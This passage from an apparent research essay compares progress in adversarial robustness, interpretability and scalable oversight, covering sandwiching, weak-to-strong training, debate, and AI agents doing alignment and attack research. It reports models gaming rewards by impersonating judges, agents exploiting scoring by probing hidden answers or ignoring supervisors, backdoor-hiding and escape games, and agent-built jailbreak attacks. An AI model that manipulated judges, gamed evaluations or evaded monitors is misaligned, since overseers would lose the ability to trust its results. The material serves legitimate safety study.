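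Cammarata's essay implies a different objection, that current ideas of what to look for may be too crude. He thinks "deception" is a useful starting point, but that the mechanisms behind deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that researchers will discover only by looking. A team that starts from a deception benchmark might then get good at detecting a category that doesn't match the real mechanisms. Chemists would have had the same trouble if they had measured progress by how well they detected "earth" and "fire".

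Nanda's approach seems safer for tools that companies need soon. A company that wants to know whether its model recognises a test can use a crude direction in activation space today and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Cammarata's approach could achieve more if his predictions about networks continue to hold, but someone has to turn "understanding the whole network" into predictions that could fail. Tigges and colleagues made a good start on this for single neurons. The next step would be to describe a group of neurons and predict an unusual behaviour from the descriptions alone, before running the model.

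### Would clear benchmarks speed the field up?

The history of adversarial robustness research gives little reason to expect that a clear benchmark will produce rapid progress. From 2020 onwards, RobustBench and its standard attack made it hard to publish false claims of robustness, but the best CIFAR-10 score rose much more slowly than before. The benchmark exposed defences that didn't work, but it couldn't reduce the resources needed to train robust networks.

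In interpretability, poor measurement may have done more harm, because it could mislead researchers about what networks are like. Cammarata says that he and Olah showed only one circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and that he never saw another. They took it as evidence that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to use. He now finds that no later neuron uses that combination. If he is right, requiring a simple check that something used the stored information would have exposed the mistake years earlier.

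The field's reliance on one network, InceptionV1, made the problem worse. Sharing a network let researchers build on each other's findings, but this one turns out to be unusually hard to interpret. When Cammarata's group first studied it, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He later retrained it with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He found that versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. By his account, researchers had mistaken a fault in one old design for a general property of neural networks. Tests on several networks might have revealed this too.

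A premature benchmark could also have done harm. Reconstruction and sparsity were precise and easy to compute and compare, and researchers spent years improving them before SAEBench showed that they were only loosely related to usefulness. If everyone had agreed in 2023 to judge the field by those two metrics, researchers who wanted to go back to studying neurons would have found it harder to get their work considered.

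Several separate tests therefore look more useful for now than one leaderboard. Predicting a neuron's effects, making swaps like the one in the addition task, and auditing networks for planted flaws each check a different claim, and a method that fails all three probably isn't worth keeping. These tests would help researchers discard bad methods faster, which took years for some robustness defences. They would not make it easier to produce a complete account of a large network. We also can't judge how hard that will be from the slow progress on robustness, because the difficulty of training networks to resist every allowed change has no obvious counterpart in describing a network that already exists.

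## How can oversight be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

Researchers test oversight on questions whose answers they know, and keep those answers from the overseer. So far, some methods have helped a weak overseer judge a stronger model's work in programming, mathematics or reading comprehension, while others have helped little. Nobody has shown that the successful methods also work on tasks where no one can check the answers.

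Robustness researchers mostly did not have this problem, because their test images came with correct labels. But suppose an AI system writes a million lines of code and an overseer approves them. To check whether the overseer was right, an experimenter needs someone who understands the code better than the overseer does, and if such a person exists, they could have reviewed the code in the first place.

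### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed getting around this by choosing overseers who know less than the best people available. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who oversee it and the experts who check the result. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, and they can't consult doctors or the medical literature. Doctors then judge the advice to determine whether the non-experts' method worked.

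Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, with an answer key in place of the experts. Participants could chat with an unreliable language model but couldn't retrain it. Some answered questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice tests in many subjects. Others had five minutes to answer questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words.

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
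|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model beat the best result for the model alone by about ten points on both tasks. The experiment was small, with four participants per task and 100 questions in each condition. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth participant on each task who, without any help, did better than the model, since sandwiching needs overseers who know less than the model. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which nobody could do for a real overseer. On exam questions where the participants' combined vote gave an answer 99% confidence, that answer was right only 81% of the time.

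Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the exam data and found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and accepting the model's answer when you don't. A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Someone who scores 57.2% on four-option questions without help might know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If they accept the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57.2% of those questions, their score is

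$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.76$$

which is very close to the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues measured. A person following this strategy never catches a mistake on a question they couldn't have answered anyway. Once a model knows everything its overseer knows, the strategy does no better than the model alone.

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that most people would find hard and that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. An overseer who accepted every answer would score 75%, so a useful method has to beat that. Half of the 192 participants read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This improved their accuracy when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

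### Weak teachers and strong students

Experiments with people are slow, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small language model in the overseer's place. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could do, which they call the strong ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

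$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the strong ceiling 80%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would score 0.

A student can outperform its supervisor because it may already have learned the relevant skill in earlier training, in which case the labels only need to show what the trainer wants. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR was only about 0.25, but it rose to nearly 0.8 when the researchers added a training term that favored the student's own predictions over the labels.

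The results were much worse on the task most like real oversight, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. There the PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. On chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors were almost useless, while those closer to the student in size could produce a PGR above 0.4. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also reports larger improvements when the two models are closer in size. This is discouraging because people most want these methods when the gap between supervisor and student is large.

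Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiments may be too easy. The students were pretrained on a great deal of human-written text, including good human work on similar tasks, but a model with superhuman abilities may have no such examples to learn from. Future models will also be good at modeling how people think, so a model trained on human labels could learn to predict what a person would say, including the person's errors. The students in these experiments had less opportunity to learn the small supervisors' typical errors, and larger students copied fewer of those errors than smaller ones did.

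In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given the problem to AI agents. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The best method also worked on other tasks, reaching 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the programming results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score improved by half a point, which could easily be noise.

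The agents could submit unlimited attempts, and they received a score based on the correct answers each time. A developer overseeing work that nobody can mark would have no such scores. Burns and colleagues measured a smaller version of this advantage by using correct labels to choose when to stop training, which raised the PGR by about 0.05 on chat preferences and 0.15 on language tasks. The 0.94 in mathematics is therefore better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had developed that method on different data.

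The agents also found ways to get a high score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor. Another ran the code it was supposed to assess and read off the result. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

### Debates with and without a hidden text

In many debate experiments, the judge is at a disadvantage because the debaters have read a whole text, while the judge sees only the passages they quote. Software confirms that the quotations are genuine. In 2022 trials, human debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, but skilled human debaters did in later trials. In 2024, language models also debated successfully.

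In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and the judges were mostly weaker models. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Debate helped judges do better on these tasks than they did alone, though not better than judges who could read the text themselves. On the other tasks, such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge had the same information as the debaters but less skill, and debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

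A likely reason is that a debater can give the judge a missing fact in one sentence but can't pass on the ability to follow a proof. This makes it hard to design a realistic test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that hiding a text from the judge doesn't weaken the judge's reasoning, whereas a superhuman system would probably also reason better than its human judges. Using a much weaker model as the judge reproduces more of that gap in reasoning, but such a judge may be unable to follow the arguments at all.

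Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. Debate did better on every task, but this comparison favors debate because the experimenters made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. They learned more when they let the models choose which answer to defend. A consultant convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong, but the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice in a debate.

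Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found larger gains in some cases without hiding anything from the judge (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026). One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic argued that it was right or wrong, and a weaker model then judged the solution. The table compares this with consultancy in which the consultant defends its own solution. The gain is in points of macro-F1, which equally weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

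| Task | Debaters (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

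The judge's own ability to solve the problems doesn't explain these differences. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one logic problem in eight and still benefited a great deal. Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checks the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairings that gained nothing. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but this one is plausible, because a judge that can't write a program may still be able to check a critic's claim that the program fails on a particular input.

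*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial in which debate helped human judges somewhat. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as supersonic aircraft, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant made no significant difference. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%.

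The same debates had mixed effects on language-model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop may be due to chance. Both models started out far more accurate than the human participants, so the debates had less room to improve their accuracy.

### Debate as a way to train models

Debate is meant to provide a reliable reward during training, which these trials didn't test. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge that set the reward. The judge stayed fixed throughout, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

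Without a critic, the model learned to manipulate the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every answer. The judge's verdicts became less reliable, and the model's accuracy eventually fell. With a critic that trained alongside the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate recovered 2.1 of a possible 4.7 points, or 45%. This figure isn't comparable with those of Burns and colleagues, because its baseline is ordinary training with the same judge rather than the judge's own performance.

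The more important gain may be that accuracy didn't collapse after the peak, since a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so the researchers limited its objections to between 50 and 150 words. They think exploiting the judge is the default outcome of debate training without such limits. A developer can easily spot a critic that always wins, but a subtler imbalance might show up only in accuracy figures, which the developer wouldn't have in real use.

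In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to under fifty words. With this weaker judge, letting the first model answer the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues, who did no training, found that such replies made no measurable difference.

### What happens as the gap grows

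In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as models become more capable. They had models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other to maintain it. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In a programming game, one model hides a backdoor (a secret flaw that a chosen input triggers) and another inspects the code. In a simulated crisis, an AI system tries to escape from a company while a monitor tries to stop it. In debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are its opponents.

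From the results, they gave each model an Elo rating, the kind chess players have, for each role in each game. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

so equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about one game in 11. The scaling laws describe how these ratings rise with a model's general ability, which has an Elo rating of its own. In debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at defeating the judge. In the programming game, general ability helped the model hiding the backdoor more than the one looking for it.

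An overseer could work up to a much stronger system in steps, overseeing a slightly stronger model that then oversees a stronger one, and so on. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is only 59%. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the programming game and 9.4% in the simulated crisis. The chances fall further for stronger systems.

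These figures are useful for comparing the games, but they don't estimate how often real oversight would work. People could often see the backdoors easily, and a language model decided who won the simulated crisis. More capable models scored higher because their backdoors functioned more often, not because they hid them better. If future models get better at hiding backdoors, the overseer's chances could fall faster than the scaling laws predict.

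### Do AI companies use these methods?

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they had found no documented case of production use at a leading company. They said this in passing and had not surveyed companies, but the other evidence from that year is consistent with it. Google DeepMind's debate training was a research experiment, and Anthropic saw no clear gain from the weak-to-strong method it tried on its production system. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review published in September 2026, describes ranking debate and its alternatives for agents in production as premature.

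The statement depends on what counts as scalable oversight. Developers often use one AI model to score another's answers during training, and Bodkin and colleagues themselves mention that Anthropic relies partly on automatic reviews of AI-written code. If any use of AI to check AI counts, scalable oversight is already routine. But there are no documented cases of developers using protocols such as debate, which aim to let an overseer reach reliable verdicts on work by a more capable system. Companies keep much of their training private, so the lack of public documentation is only modest evidence that they don't use these protocols.

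### Tests against models that don't try hard enough

Many robustness defences looked effective because their designers had tested them with weak attacks. Oversight researchers could repeat this mistake by testing on models that make honest errors or lie badly. Suppose a model makes ten equally common kinds of error, and an overseer catches every error of nine kinds but none of the tenth. On an ordinary test, the overseer catches 90% of errors. If training then teaches the model which errors get through, it may make only the tenth kind, and the overseer will catch none.

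Most of the debate trials relied on prompts to make a model argue for a false answer. Developers train these models to be truthful, and Carro and colleagues had to add a rule to stop the two debaters from drifting towards the same position. A model that argues for a false answer only because of a prompt may be easier to beat than one rewarded in training for being convincing, and this would make debate look more effective than it is. The consultant baseline has the same weakness. Recchia and colleagues note that the researcher who proposed letting consultants choose their answer also wanted to train them to persuade, but neither their own experiments nor the 2024 trials included this training.

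The 2026 training experiment came closer to realistic pressure, because the model had many chances to learn what the judge would accept. In some runs, the researchers also told the model to give wrong answers, and training for reward overcame the instruction. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. Early on, the model sometimes said in its answer that it was supposed to be wrong. A model that had learned to hide its errors might behave very differently.

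Researchers can make these tests much harder with existing methods. Where they know the correct answers, they can reward a model only when its answer is wrong and the overseer approves it, then measure how often the model succeeds after long training. This would be the counterpart of an adaptive attack, and outsiders could run it against any published protocol, as they did when they tested defences for image classifiers.

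A protocol that survived an attack in mathematics could still fail on a research plan or a question of values, where a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from one that only seems sound. Researchers could partly test for this with questions whose answers will soon be known, such as the result of an experiment in progress. The overseer would commit to a verdict, and the result would show whether it was right. This wouldn't work for mistakes that may never be discovered, such as a subtle flaw in a safety study that nobody repeats.

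## Does a record set by human researchers still predict speed?

The record of robustness research is a better guide to which kinds of problem are hard than to how many years they will take, because people did nearly all of that work and AI agents now do a growing share of research. Agents speed up research most when a computer can score the results. Robust accuracy is easy to score, at least for images, so robustness research could now speed up more than research on interpretability or oversight. But so far there is more evidence of agents breaking defences than of agents building lasting ones.

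### Years, effort and ideas

Suppose solving a problem takes 100 researcher-years of work. If the work can be divided up, ten people would finish in ten years, and 100 people, or AI agents that do the work of 100 people, would finish in one. But if the work includes ten experiments that each take six months and build on the one before, it takes at least five years, however many researchers there are. And if the solution needs an idea that nobody has had yet, someone might have it next month, or researchers might spend decades on variations of old ideas.

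A slow decade could result from a shortage of labour, ideas or computing power. Robustness research doesn't seem to have lacked labour, since the field produced nine thousand papers, though weak testing wasted much of the work behind them. The best results mostly extended one old idea, adversarial training, which suggests that ideas or computing power were scarcer than labour.

Far fewer people have worked on AI safety. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* puts the number of full-time researchers on catastrophic risks from AI at about 100 in 2018 and about 600 by 2025. If the number rose steadily, they did roughly 2,500 researcher-years of work across all topics in the field. The count leaves out people who study interpretability for other reasons. Slow progress by so few people would be weaker evidence that a problem is hard than slow progress by thousands, and extra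 effort could help more.

This is part of the case for automation. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that ensuring the safety of AI systems far more capable than people could take a huge amount of work in a short time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. In the weak-to-strong experiment by Wen and colleagues, nine agents worked a total of 800 hours in five days, about as many as one person works in 20 weeks. An agent may achieve more or less in an hour than a person does, but calendar years are no longer a good measure of effort.

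### Agents that train models to behave better

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to train out of small language models. For each kind, four agents first read the literature and wrote a shared survey. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and received a score. The agents shared their findings, so they could build on each other's best methods. They were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

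Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five benchmarks. If the model scored $s_0$ on a benchmark before training and $s$ afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the method closed this share of the gap:

$$c = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, $(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_m)^{1/m}$ for $m$ benchmarks. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, although the ordinary average of those shares is 57%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by making progress only on the easiest ones.

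| Misbehaviour | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions planted in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
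| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents were optimising these scores, so results on other tests matter more. Chen and colleagues held out one benchmark for each kind of misbehaviour, and the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. Some of these benchmarks were similar to the ones the agents worked on. The one for power seeking, for example, used different games from the same collection. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test for up to five turns. The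 agents' methods improved behaviour in almost every comparison, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Using a variety of benchmarks seems to have been important, because methods that agents developed on only one benchmark did not carry over. Similarly, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to a blackmail test made blackmail much rarer on that test but did not improve the model's results on a separate assessment of its behaviour.

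The methods that produced these gains may also have made the model worse at following instructions. Its instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's abilities, but their test was too small to confirm a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. They also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

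Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven kinds of misbehaviour, and for each kind the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The comparison is therefore mostly evidence for the value of being able to make many attempts easily.

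Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports a further trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, while full alignment training closed 72% in the released model. Here the agent was optimising Petri scores directly, so Petri no longer provided an independent check.

### Agents that break defences and agents that build them

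*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break image defences without help. It collected 51 working implementations from real research projects and 24 simpler ones written as teaching exercises. An attack counted as a success if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The best agent on the real projects, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51. By July 2025, Carlini and colleagues had a combination of agents that broke 37% of the real projects' defences and 87% of the exercises.

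Messy code caused much of the difficulty. The Claude 3.7 agent got only 31 of the 51 defences into a form it could run attacks on, and obtained usable gradients from 22. No agent in the original test broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so these figures probably understate what they can do now.

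Academics rarely regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so attackers have tended to publish only when they could break many at once. The agent's attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. If an agent can test each new defence at that price, a faulty one might mislead other researchers for days instead of years.

Agents have also designed new attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave agents the code for more than 30 existing attacks on language models and had them repeatedly modify and test it. The best new algorithm, which the agents developed on unrelated models, succeeded every time against a large version of MetaSecAlign, the model trained to ignore injected instructions. The best earlier automated method succeeded 82% of the time.

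Most of this improvement came from recombining and tuning attacks that people had invented, and agents that started with only one of those attacks did much worse. New ideas were rare, which the researchers suspect was due to how they set up the agents. *Automatic Attack Discovery for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that attacks designed by a language model beat hand-designed ones, this time against classifiers that learn new categories from a few examples. Asking the model for an attack once worked poorly, and the gains came from repeated testing and revision, so in both cases automation has so far contributed more effort than new ideas.

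Better automated attacks could also help defenders, who have lacked attacks strong enough for adversarial training of language models. But the *Claudini* experiments compared the agents' algorithms only with other automated attacks, so they don't show whether agents can now match the human experts who outperformed automated attacks in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

Two of the ten results from Chen and colleagues are defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, which are robustness problems. But the agents developed these defences against fixed sets of attacks. Many earlier defences did well against fixed attacks and then failed against adaptive ones, and Petri's short conversations can't replace testing by an attacker who studies the defence.

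*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) tested a system that automatically revises the software around an AI agent in response to failures. The resulting defences reduced the success rates of four kinds of fixed attack to between 1.0% and 15.4%, lower than any handmade defence in the comparison achieved. They also remained robust in two tests with adaptive attacks. This is encouraging, but two tests cover only a small part of what determined outsiders would try.

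Agents had made no visible difference to the CIFAR-10 leaderboard by July 2026, when Bunzel found no adversarially trained model newer than 2024. The compute required may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues gave each agent a processor that can do roughly $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations in half an hour, while training the record-setting robust model took more than $10^{21}$. An agent can't try 150 variations on a training run hundreds of times larger without far more compute. It would have to look for improvements on small networks, and those might not work on large ones.

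### How much depends on having a score

Suppose one proposal in 100 works. With a reliable test, agents that make 150 proposals have a 78% chance of finding at least one that works. But if the test also passes 5% of the proposals that don't work, only about 17% of the proposals that pass will work, and making ten times as many proposals doesn't raise that share. Someone still has to sort the real successes from the false ones.

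The people running these experiments agree that having a score matters. Chen and colleagues chose misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure, and contrasted it with scalable oversight, which they call hard to supervise. Their report now also appears under the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the earlier weak-to-strong task was unusually well suited to automation. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) considers designing and running experiments the most obvious fit for current AI. He treats conceptual work, which includes deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, as a separate problem.

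However, experimenters need a score to tell whether their agents have succeeded, so they mostly report results on tasks that have one. Agents might do well on some unscored problems without anyone having good evidence of it. A score doesn't guarantee that agents will do well, either. Chen and colleagues' agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap using the same procedure, and the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* failed on most real defences even though a computer could check every attack.

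Agents can also exploit a score. In the weak-to-strong experiment, they recovered some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of the tricks their agents used, and limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmitting an unchanged method to get a lucky result. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might manipulate the evaluation.

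All three fields have some problems where progress can be scored and some where it can't. Robustness has a clear score for image classifiers but not for jailbreaks, and interpretability has one for finding planted secrets but not for understanding a whole network. In oversight, the agents' near-perfect result on the weak-to-strong task depended on the experimenters having the correct answers. Automation may therefore help more with image robustness than with supervising work that nobody can check, but that advantage doesn't extend to every robustness problem.

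### Checking what agents find

Agents may also help with the unscored problems. They can build benchmarks and inspect far more neurons than people could, as in Cammarata's audit. Carlsmith expects automated researchers to do a huge amount of work testing and improving methods for oversight and transparency. Much of interpretability consists of small, repetitive investigations, so automating them could remove a bottleneck.

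But people still have to decide whether a new benchmark measures the right thing. Before using an existing benchmark, Chen and colleagues read roughly 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. If agents produced a thousand new benchmarks, checking them the same way would require people to read about 50,000 items, unless they trusted other agents to read them.

Reading the agents' research can also be difficult. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, in which each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who looked through them often came away with a wrong impression. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, spent far less time understanding and checking their agents' solutions than they would have spent devising them, though they expect both tasks to get harder if developers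 reward agents only for results.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents could lead people to believe a dangerous system is safe even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. On tasks that are hard to supervise, some errors go unnoticed, and agents with the same weights and training data may share them, as panels of AI judges do. If they do, a hundred agreeing findings are much weaker evidence than they seem. Human researchers also share biases, as the paper acknowledges, so replacing agents with people would not remove the problem.

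The need for human checking limits how much agents can speed up research. If people have to do a share $c$ of the original work themselves, and agents do the rest $s$ times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{c + (1-c)/s}$$

If agents work 100 times faster than people, the project speeds up about 50 times when people do 1% of the work, 9 times when they do 10%, and twice when they do half. The human share could be close to zero for an attack on an image classifier. It is likely to be much larger for checking a claim that researchers have found every dangerous mechanism in a network. Developers could reduce the human share by having AI systems check that claim too, but they would then need a way to tell whether those systems were right.
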